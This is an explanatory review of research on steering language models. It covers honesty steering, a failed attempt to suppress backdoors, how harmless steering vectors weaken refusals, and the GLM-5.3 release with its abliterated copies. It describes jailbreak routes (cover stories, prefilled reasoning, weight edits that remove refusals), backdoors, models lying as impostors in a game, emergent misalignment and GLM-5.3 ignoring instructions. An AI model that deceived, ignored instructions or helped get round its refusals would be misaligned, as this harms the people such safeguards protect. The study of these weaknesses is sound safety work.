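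None of the three models was at the frontier even in January 2026. All were dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and none ran with step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues say they did not test reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They describe running the cap in a real product as an open challenge.

### Correcting tokens one at a time

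Herbster and colleagues (April 2026) studied a harsher situation, in which the system prompt itself tells the model to misbehave. In the honesty test, the prompt assigns the model a job, describes a mistake it made earlier, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review, and tells it to deflect questions about the mistake. The affected user then asks about it, and the answer counts as dishonest if it leaves out the mistake. In a second test, the prompts tell the model to be dismissive towards people in distress.

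The researchers compared constant addition with two methods that treat each token separately. Both leave a token alone if its component along the honesty direction is above a threshold, which comes from a classifier trained on honest and dishonest responses. One method sets this component to the same value, typical of honest text, for every token below the threshold. The other reflects the component across the threshold, so tokens further below it get larger corrections.

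With a threshold of 2 and a target of 5, the target method moves a token at 1 and a token at 1.9 both to 5. The mirror method moves the first to 3 and the second only to 2.1.

On Llama 3.3 70B, all three methods recovered most of the lost honesty and compassion, but their side effects differed. Constant addition lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks and made the model repeat itself more in longer conversations. The mirror method preserved capability best. The target method did nearly as well, except when steering for honesty on Llama. There the threshold is poorly placed: ordinary text tends to lie around or below it, so the method kept steering text that didn't need it. The assistant cap has the same problem in other languages because its thresholds were set in English.

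The honesty vector also worked on problems it was not built for. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, it raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and to 75.5% with the mirror method. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made a copy of Llama less honest in general. The vector taken from the original model raised that copy's score from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target method and to 74.6% with the mirror method. The researchers also used the vector to get models to disclose hidden behaviours, which is closer to testing than to safeguarding.

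Their most striking result comes from *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by lying to their crewmates. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The 80% is cleaner evidence because the game ran on Llama, where steering for honesty with the target method had also damaged general ability. Some impostors steered that way may have lost by playing badly rather than by telling the truth.

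Per-token steering has thus undone much of the damage that constant steering caused in 2024, at least for honesty and compassion. It has not yet done so for refusal, which Herbster and colleagues leave to future work. They also cite a benchmark on which steering one trait often changed others unintentionally, including cases where a harmless-looking vector weakened refusals.

### A failure with backdoors

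A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are an attractive target for steering because a user could in principle suppress them without finding the trigger or retraining the model. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues (24 November 2026), reported an attempt to do this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters.

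The concern was that someone could add a backdoor to an abliterated model while editing it to remove refusals. Removing refusals already changes the model's weights, so a difference from the original is no warning sign. Hugging Face hosts over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, mostly uploaded by individuals, and people have downloaded some of them millions of times.

The team steered models along a direction from earlier Anthropic work, which had used six questions to build a probe that detects when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

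The comparison with random directions is the most valuable part of the experiment. A strong enough push in any direction disrupts a model, and a disrupted model may well stop carrying out its backdoor, so without this control some of the results could have been mistaken for success. The failure also shows that a direction that works for detection may not work for steering. A probe needs only a direction along which two states differ, while steering needs one that the later layers use to produce the behaviour.

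A direction built from the trigger worked better, but users of a backdoored model don't usually know the trigger, and one who did would hardly need steering. Herbster and colleagues could write examples of honest and dishonest answers because they knew what dishonesty looks like, whereas someone who downloads a suspicious model has no such examples of its hidden behaviour.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a steered model's written answers. This weakens Anthropic's finding that preventative steering does little harm, which relies on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The evidence for per-token steering is stronger because Herbster and colleagues also scored open-ended writing and whole conversations.

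Inspecting the weights may be a better approach to backdoors than steering activations. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The original of an abliterated model is usually public, so a user could try the same comparison, though they would have to distinguish the changes made by a backdoor from those made by abliteration.

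## Harmless steering that weakens refusals

The studies in this section found that steering a model for a harmless purpose, such as getting answers in a certain format, can unintentionally make it comply with harmful requests. This matters more to developers and others who steer for such purposes than to people who want a model to stop refusing, who can just ablate its refusal direction.

### Random directions and ordinary concepts

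In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) first steered models along random directions, which don't stand for any concept. They used open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and gave them 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set covering ten kinds of harm. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. In the paper's ICLR 2026 conference version, random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt.

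A second model classified the answers and counted incoherent text as safe, so gibberish did not inflate these figures. Human reviewers checked the answers it had labeled harmful and agreed with 94% of those labels.

The effect varied by model and by type of request. With 1,000 random directions at a moderate strength, the average compliance rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama complied with 13% of the requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content. On a single request about bomb-making, Llama's compliance rate reached 18%, while Falcon 3 7B's peaked at 3% and then fell because stronger steering made its answers nonsensical.

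Developers are unlikely to steer a product in a random direction, so the team also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with these features produced about as much compliance as random directions across the full set of requests, and 1 to 4 percentage points more on the bomb-making request. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one of the 100 requests. The 353 features that worked on at least five requests are better evidence of a general problem. The most effective feature worked on 35. The features that produced the most compliance had harmless-sounding labels, such as "brand identity" and verbs expressing possibility.

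The researchers then tried the "brand identity" feature in Goodfire's hosted steering service, using the default settings. When asked for a scam email, the model said it would not write one and then wrote it. It treated another harmful request as fiction and complied. A test that searches for stock refusal phrases could count the first answer as a refusal.

A feature that worked on one request seldom worked on others, so a provider can't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a handful of harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues consider comprehensive screening impractical. They also combined random directions into single vectors that worked on requests not used to build them. On average, these vectors produced about four times as much harmful compliance as random steering. The rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon 3 7B, though the method backfired on Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers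 needed only the ability to steer the model and read its answers, so a hosted service that accepts customers' own vectors would be exposed even if it kept its weights private.

### Output formats and personality traits

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests and to answer in JSON, a structured data format, both of which a developer might want. In this scenario, the developer controls the steering, and an attacker can only send prompts to the steered model. The team tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 400 harmful requests.

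Steering against refusals raised Llama 3 8B's harmful compliance rate from 2% to 38.5%. This isn't very surprising, since the vector was a refusal vector with its sign reversed and the software added it to every request. Steering Llama 2 7B toward JSON output is more informative because the format has nothing to do with safety. It raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74%, but it also raised harmful compliance from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that keeps rewriting a request succeeded 77% of the time without steering and 88.75% with JSON steering.

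Xiong and colleagues think much of this weakening happens in the first few tokens of an answer. Safety training mostly teaches a model to open with a refusal, and if it opens some other way, such as with a JSON bracket, it tends to keep answering. Their finding that steering changed the model's token probabilities most at the very start of an answer supports this explanation.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness. Each vector was a difference in means, taken from answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: four from the Qwen 2.5 family, one Llama 2 and one Gemma.

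In the most striking example, Qwen 14B complied with 4% of harmful requests when unsteered and 42% when steered towards "self-awareness". Adding simple, published prompt attacks raised the rate to 80%.

The 42% is unusually high. Without prompt attacks, most shifts in the audit were under 15 percentage points. A follow-up study by two of the same researchers, using a different judge, found that steering Qwen 14B raised compliance with plain requests by at most 5.2 points, averaged over three traits that included self-awareness. The rise under prompt attacks is better supported. The audit often found increases of more than 30 points, and the follow-up found increases of up to 48 points on Qwen 14B.

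Steering can also make a model safer. Depending on the trait, it raised the success of prompt attacks by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models refuse more harmful requests. A vector against LGBTQ rights also made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A trait's name is therefore a poor way to predict how its vector will affect safety.

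### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute these shifts to overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), and a model refuses whenever an activation's component along r is above 4. A harmful request with activation (4, 3) has a component of 4.8, so the model refuses it.

Now a developer adds v = (1, −2) to make the model's writing more formal. The dot product of v and r is 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1. Adding v therefore lowers the component from 4.8 to 3.8, and the model complies. In general, with α for the steering strength,

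r · (h + αv) = r · h + α(r · v)

so the shift depends only on the strength and the overlap. At half strength, the component falls to 4.3 and the model still refuses.

Suppose an attacker now disguises the same request, lowering its component to 4.4. The unsteered model still refuses, but half-strength steering lowers the component further to 3.9, and the model complies. A steered model can therefore pass a test that uses plain requests but fail one that uses disguised requests. This fits the audit, where prompt attacks greatly increased the effect of steering.

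To test the explanation, Li and colleagues compared each vector's overlap with the refusal direction to its effect on harmful compliance. Under one of the prompt attacks, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, meaning that the more a vector pointed against refusal, the more harmful requests the model answered. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship. The researchers chose this attack for the main analysis because it gave the clearest effect, so these correlations probably overstate the strength of the relationship.

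They then removed the overlap from each vector before steering. In the example, this turns (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2), whose dot product with r is 0. For most of the models, removing the overlap shrank the change in harmful compliance by only 15% to 25%. The change should have disappeared if overlap with r were the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons: refusal involves more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues had found, and later layers may recreate the removed component. The first reason would also explain why the correlations are so strong. A vector that points against the measured refusal direction may well point against the unmeasured ones too, so the overlap would predict weakened refusals well even though removing it would do little to restore them.

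The results in *The Rogue Scalpel* are harder to explain this way, because the harmful autoencoder features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Random directions shouldn't overlap with it much either, since Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/64. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering instead disrupts the earlier computation that produces a refusal, but they did not test this directly.

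Each account could be right about different vectors. The audit's vectors concern an assistant's character, so they plausibly overlap with refusal, and some changed compliance by tens of points. Random directions and autoencoder features had a much smaller average effect, which could come from a more general disturbance. That disturbance might not be obvious in ordinary use, since random steering at the moderate strength lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than one point.

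### Three kinds of specificity

A steering method can do what its developer wanted and still change other things. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call the absence of such side effects specificity, and they divide it into three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviour closely related to the target. If the target is fewer refusals of harmless requests, the model should still refuse harmful ones.
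- Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour under unusual conditions, such as jailbreak prompts.

A review of twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks found that most checked general specificity in some form, two checked control specificity, and none checked robust specificity.

Their own experiments tried to reduce over-refusal, such as a model declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. One method, partial orthogonalisation, is meant to protect justified refusals. It finds a direction for mistaken refusals, removes any overlap with the direction for justified ones, and ablates what is left. The table gives its results as percentages before and after steering. The last two columns show how often the model responded safely to harmful requests.

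| Model | Harmless but harmful-sounding requests answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safe answers, plain requests | Safe answers, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

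A developer who looked only at the first three columns of results would probably ship all four steered models. Only the jailbreak test, which combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, shows the drop in safety. The other four methods had the same problem, even though the researchers had adapted them to preserve justified refusals too. All five methods lowered safety against jailbreaks on all four models, by 5 to 30 points.

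Three of the four models were already weak against these jailbreaks, so steering made an existing problem worse. Goyal and Daumé also found that jailbreak prompts move a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests, as in the example above, where the disguised request started closer to the threshold. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones.

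The experiments cover only one use of steering, reducing over-refusal, but that use has obvious commercial appeal. The methods that reduced over-refusal most also tended to weaken jailbreak resistance most.

### Misalignment from a narrow task

A model fine-tuned on a narrow unsafe task, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call "emergent misalignment." In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, took the average difference between its activations and the original model's, and added that difference to the original model's activations.

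Unsteered Qwen 3.5 27B gave no harmful answers on two benchmarks of harmful requests. With the vector, it gave coherent harmful answers to 23.3% of the requests on one benchmark and 35.3% on the other, and the effect appeared in all 16 categories of request. The fine-tuned model's rates were 19.8% and 28.7%. The steered version was also more harmful than the fine-tuned one in the five other models the researchers tested, although this comparison is a little uneven because they could adjust the steering strength. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice also raised the rate of harmful answers.

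These vectors came from deliberately bad training data, so they were not harmless. Vectors derived from secure code had no comparable effect, and the team concludes that steering is not inherently unsafe. A developer could accidentally create the same risk by using a vector from a fine-tuned model without knowing that the model's training data contained bad advice.

"Misalignment" is also a broad word for what Cao and colleagues measured, which was how models responded to direct harmful requests. Earlier studies of emergent misalignment used open-ended questions, and distinguished it from an ordinary jailbreak because a misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests. Cao and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a vector from one narrow task can weaken refusals on many topics, but weaker evidence that it changes a model's character more generally.

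### Reducing the side effects

The simplest remedy is to steer less strongly, which reduces the shift in the dot-product example but also reduces the effect the developer wanted. The rate of harmful answers also doesn't always rise steadily with steering strength. As Cao and colleagues increased the strength on Qwen 3.5 27B, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 37.4% and then fell to zero. At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count, so the zero reflects the model's incoherence. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore reassuring only if the model can still answer coherently.

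Results also don't transfer well between models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the larger models in the audit generally changed more under prompt attacks than the smaller ones, even though they were safer without steering. This is some reason to worry about larger models, but none of these studies tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters.

The audit and Goyal and Daumé's results suggest that removing the vector's overlap with refusal, or orthogonalising it, does too little. In the follow-up to the audit, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) therefore searched for a better direction to remove. Their procedure adjusts this direction step by step to make the steered model at least as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered model, while keeping the vector's intended effect and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests.

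They tested the corrected vectors for three traits: self-awareness, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. The table shows the harmful compliance rate, in per cent, averaged over these traits and seven settings, one with plain requests and six with prompt attacks.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
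| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped noticeably only on the 14B model, but removing the learned direction brought all three models' rates of compliance with harmful requests close to or below their unsteered levels. In the worst combination of trait and attack, steered Llama complied with 51.2% of harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction left this rate at 51.4%, while removing the learned direction lowered it to 8.3%. Removing the learned direction also worked against three kinds of attack that the researchers had not used to find it.

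The corrected vectors mostly kept their intended effect. On average, the effect was slightly stronger than before on two of the models and about 12% weaker on Qwen 14B. On a test of borderline requests, false refusals rose by at most about four points compared with the original vectors. When the researchers dropped both the limit on false refusals and the requirement to keep the intended effect, one steered Llama model refused about half of the harmless requests in that test.

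Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm steering does to safety can largely be separated from its benefit. Their results mostly support this for the vectors they tested. If the procedure only removed the harmful part of a vector, harmful compliance should return to the unsteered rate. It came close to that rate on Llama and Qwen 14B, but fell well below it on Qwen 7B. The corrected vectors must be pushing the 7B model towards refusal, which the procedure rewards. This is good for a developer, but it means that the correction works partly by adding a safeguard on this model.

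Xiong and colleagues tried the simpler approach of including harmful prompts in the data used to build the vector, which reduced the side effects in a preliminary study. They also recommend that developers treat a steering vector like a software patch by testing the model with and without it, including automated attacks in the tests, and repeating the tests whenever they change the vector or its strength. The same caution applies to researchers who steer a model during a safety evaluation, because the vector may change more than the behaviour they are studying.

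This advice is practical for a company that ships one model with one fixed vector. It is much harder to follow for a service that lets customers choose among thousands of features and set their strengths, since each choice can weaken refusals on different requests. Such a service would do better to also check the answers with a separate filter that the steering does not affect.

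## GLM-5.3: an open-weight release and its modified copies

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. It builds working cyberattacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. In the late summer of 2026, within days of GLM-5.3's release, copies appeared that had been edited to remove its refusals. These edits were deliberate, unlike the accidental weakening of refusals that can happen when a developer steers a model towards a tidier output format. The case shows what abliteration does to a model whose refusals might be preventing harm.

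### Two weeks between announcement and release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it gave access only to selected security partners. Z.ai had trained the model in this skill by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

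*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. It also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

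A person who downloads the model is sure to get only its safety training, because screening and monitoring normally run on the provider's servers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had already described this problem in July, when it assessed the previous model, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, added that users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts.

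The two weeks could still help, because Z.ai's partners had time to use the model to look for flaws before everyone else could. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these "temporary guardrails" with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. It also reports that on 17 August, when Z.ai had not yet released the weights, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills.

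Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August. The model has 320 billion parameters. Its MIT licence lets anyone modify and redistribute it, so the people who published edited copies did not need to break the licence.

### How capable the model is

The danger of a model that no longer refuses harmful requests depends on what it can do. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September in a post titled *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the two. Both assessments used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, or exploits.

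| Assessor and test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic, 100 tasks on open-source software | 4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI, ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |

Anthropic and CAISI scored ExploitBench differently, which can make their results look contradictory. Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt, and 50 successes in 410 attempts is 12%. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. If a model completes a certain exploit one time in ten, Anthropic's method would score it 10% on that task. Under CAISI's method, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and partial credit for the failures raises the score further.

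CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". On a combined measure, it put the model about four months behind the best that US companies had by September. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview is consistent with that estimate, although it sounds more alarming. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, a little over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

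Other testers also found a large step up from earlier open models. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, and that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 had scored zero on Anthropic's open-source tasks.

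Vonk describes two further sessions in which Anthropic looked at how much human help the model needs, which benchmarks don't measure. In the first, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. In the second, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Both sessions involved professionals who knew where the model should look and could recognise a real result, so a beginner would probably need more time and achieve less.

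### Anthropic's test of the refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses if a user plainly asks it to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways to get around this refusal in a simulated environment, with 50 trials of each. The first was a cover story, in which the prompt told the model it was taking part in a red-team exercise, an authorised mock attack. The second was prefilling, in which the user writes the opening of the model's private reasoning as though the model had already decided to go ahead. The third was abliteration. This table is based on Vonk's account.

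| Method | What the user has to control | GLM-5.3 complied | The same method on hosted Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | The prompt | 64% | Anthropic tried it and Claude refused |
| Prefilled reasoning | The start of the model's reasoning | 92% | Anthropic's interface does not allow it |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | Users do not have the weights |

Fasano and colleagues give the same range, 64% to 100%, and write that the attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. All three methods failed, but for different reasons, as the last column shows. Claude withstood the cover story, which counts in favour of its training and filters. The other two methods failed because Anthropic controls the servers, and they would presumably be worth trying on Claude if its weights ever leaked.

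The simulation did not execute any code, so it measured the model's willingness to help and could not show whether an attack would have worked (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*, citing The Decoder). The 100% means the edited model went along with the task in all 50 trials. The model fails most of the time on exploit benchmarks, so its success rate at real attacks would probably be far lower.

Anthropic also measured refusals on three standard sets of harmful requests. The original model refused over 90% of them. Blanco reports that the edited model refused about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT. These figures are not directly comparable with the HarmBench results of Arditi and colleagues, who counted an answer as a success only if it was harmful. A model that doesn't refuse a request may still answer it badly or evasively.

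Anthropic's team used about 2,200 hours of GPU time, or roughly $4,400, on its first attempt at the edit. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. A criminal group or a small company could easily afford either sum. The expense would put off a casual user, who can instead download a copy that somebody else has edited.

Vonk says the edited model lost nothing on science questions, and Blanco describes the loss of capability as close to none, which agrees with most of the earlier work on abliteration. But science questions are only a rough guide to exploit writing. A model can answer a chemistry question in one step, while an exploit may take hundreds, and damage too slight to see in a single answer could add up over that many steps. An ExploitBench score for the edited copy would be better evidence.

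### What the weight edit added to prompting

In this test, abliteration changed GLM-5.3 from a model that refuses to one that complies every time. But anyone who can edit the model's weights can also prefill its reasoning, which takes little effort and worked in 92% of trials without the edit. Abliteration therefore added 8 percentage points to what the same person could already do.

Each method had 50 trials, so the 8-point gap between abliteration and prefilling is a difference of four trials. If the two methods were equally effective and four of their 100 trials failed, all four failures would be in the prefilling group about 6% of the time. The test therefore gives only modest evidence that abliteration makes the model more compliant than prefilling does. The 36-point gap between abliteration and the cover story is much too large to be due to chance.

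Even that gap may matter less than it seems, because a user can try again. If each attempt with the cover story had an independent 64% chance of working, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again, but an attacker who kept trying would still succeed more than 64% of the time.

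The edit's main advantages over a cover story are practical, and a compliance rate doesn't capture them. A cover story has to suit the request. A red-team exercise is a plausible reason for attacking a server, but not for requesting a scam letter or instructions for a poison. Abliteration removes refusals for nearly everything at once, as the results on the three sets of harmful requests show, so the user can ask plainly.

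The difference between prefilling and editing the model is probably larger on long tasks. An agent that works for hours calls the model repeatedly, and an unedited model can refuse on any call. Someone who relies on prefilling may have to step in each time. With an edited model, nobody has to watch for refusals, which matters in sessions like the one Anthropic ran, where the human contributed less than an hour in a day.

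An edited model is also easy to share, whereas each new user has to learn how to prefill reasoning. Abliteration is therefore a convenience for a skilled attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on their own servers. It matters more to people who could not have bypassed the refusals themselves, or who use the model through a service that doesn't let them prefill its reasoning.

### Who reports the numbers

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor to them. Vonk notes that Anthropic ends its post by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which can be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time". He leans the other way himself, since he often argues for running models at home. The wider dispute over open-weight models is also partly commercial. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight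 models every three to five months, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

In presenting its results, Anthropic wrote that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" and, according to Vonk, did not mention the two-week delay. The phrase fairly describes what a determined user faces after downloading the model, but it is unfair if it suggests that Z.ai did nothing, since the original model refused more than nine in ten harmful requests.

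Anthropic's interest is a weaker reason to doubt the measurements. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute all confirm that the model is unusually capable, but none of them has published a test of abliteration, so the figures of 100% and 2% to 12% come from Anthropic alone. However, anyone with the weights and a few thousand dollars can repeat the experiment, so Anthropic would risk a quick and public correction if it exaggerated. Other developers had also published their edited copies before Anthropic reported on its own.

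### Copies for download and access for sale

Stokel-Walker reported in November that Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, was hosting more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags indicating removed safeguards. GLM-5.3 did not yet exist in July. The figure is hard to compare with the counts by Nanda and by Harabor and colleagues, who counted models with "abliterated" in their names. All of these totals are a poor measure of danger, because they count a small chat model that can barely write a working program the same as a copy of GLM-5.3.

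Stokel-Walker also describes Hugging Face's content policy and the removal of one model. Removing a model stops new downloads from that page, but people who have already saved copies can keep them and upload them again under another name or on another site. Removal may still be worthwhile because it makes edited models harder for casual users to come across.

Most people who downloaded a copy of GLM-5.3 could not run it, because the weights come in 141 parts and need data-centre hardware. They would have to rent servers and set them up, or find someone who had already done so.

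By early September, a start-up was selling access to a modified copy of GLM-5.3. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company abliterated the model itself and runs the result on its own servers. The company advertises it for offensive cyber operations, red teaming and tests of AI agents, tasks that other models often decline. A second company serves an edited DeepSeek model in the same way, according to the links accompanying Lambert's podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026).

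When a modified copy with its refusals removed is hosted, customers don't need their own servers to run it or a cover story to get past refusals. In this respect, a hosted copy is riskier than a file on Hugging Face that only a few hundred organisations could use.

It is safer in another respect. The start-up does not offer the edited weights for download, so it has the same control over its customers that Anthropic has over Claude's. It could check who they are, keep records, screen requests with a separate filter and cut off anyone who abuses the service. It may not do so, since its selling point is that the model does not refuse. But it has a name, customers and a bank account, so a court or regulator can reach it. Vonk describes whoever strips a model and posts the result as "a third party answerable to no one", which fits an anonymous uploader much better than a business.

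### The case for distributing modified models

The strongest argument for these modified copies comes from security work. A tester whom a company hires to break into its own systems needs the same exploits as a criminal, and a model that judges by the request alone will refuse both. Such a tester can truthfully tell GLM-5.3 that the request is part of a red-team exercise. When Anthropic used that explanation as a cover story, the model helped in 64% of trials, so an honest tester might still be refused about a third of the time. The edit removes these over-refusals.

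Defenders can also get access to a capable model through a restricted programme, without the model being released to everyone. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview. But small firms and volunteers who maintain widely used programs may have trouble getting in, and they need protection from the same attacks.

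Some of the case for modified copies is a case for open models in general. The DeepLearning.AI column *when guardrails go wrong* argues that openness makes technology safer because more people can examine it, and cites the accidental attack on Hugging Face in July as a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. Vonk argues that running a model on your own machine gives you control, because nobody can withdraw it, raise its price or quietly change it. These benefits are real, but the unedited GLM-5.3 already provides nearly all of them, so they don't justify removing its refusals. A defender of abliteration would also have to argue that control over a model includes control over what it refuses.

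That further claim is reasonable for a novelist whose model refuses to write a murder scene, but it gets weaker as the possible harm to other people grows. Abliteration is also an imprecise way to act on it, because it removes refusals in general. A security tester needs a model that will write exploits but has no professional use for one that will also help with a poisoning. Lee and colleagues showed in small models that steering can remove refusals for a single category without removing the others. A copy of GLM-5.3 edited that narrowly would serve the tester about as well and would come close to the middle way that Arditi has called for.

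### The case against

Much of the published criticism is also about capable open models, modified or not. The Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), about GLM-5.2, reports that security researchers worry such models make advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to access. GLM-5.2 rivalled leading closed models at about half the running cost.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that few parts of the criminal economy are held back by any one task, so a tool that writes a better exploit helps criminals less than one that assists with many tasks at once. He expects attackers to manage teams of AI agents that break into a network, stay there and spread, with people checking in now and then. Privacy is central to his argument, because nobody sees what a criminal does with a model on a private machine. Anthropic has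 documented such agent attacks by people who used its own models, which it could do because it sees what passes through its servers.

Abliteration matters to Saxe's scenario because refusals would interrupt a largely unattended attack. An unedited model that refuses one time in ten needs a person on hand to get it to continue. On this view, labour limits how many victims one group can attack, and an edited model reduces the labour needed.

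Limiting the distribution of these models can give defenders time to patch, even if attackers will eventually get them, as is often argued. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders with early access therefore have roughly four to seven months to work before everyone has the same capability. A later Lawfare column calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should put more work into securing their own and companies' systems, which is sound advice whatever one thinks of abliteration.

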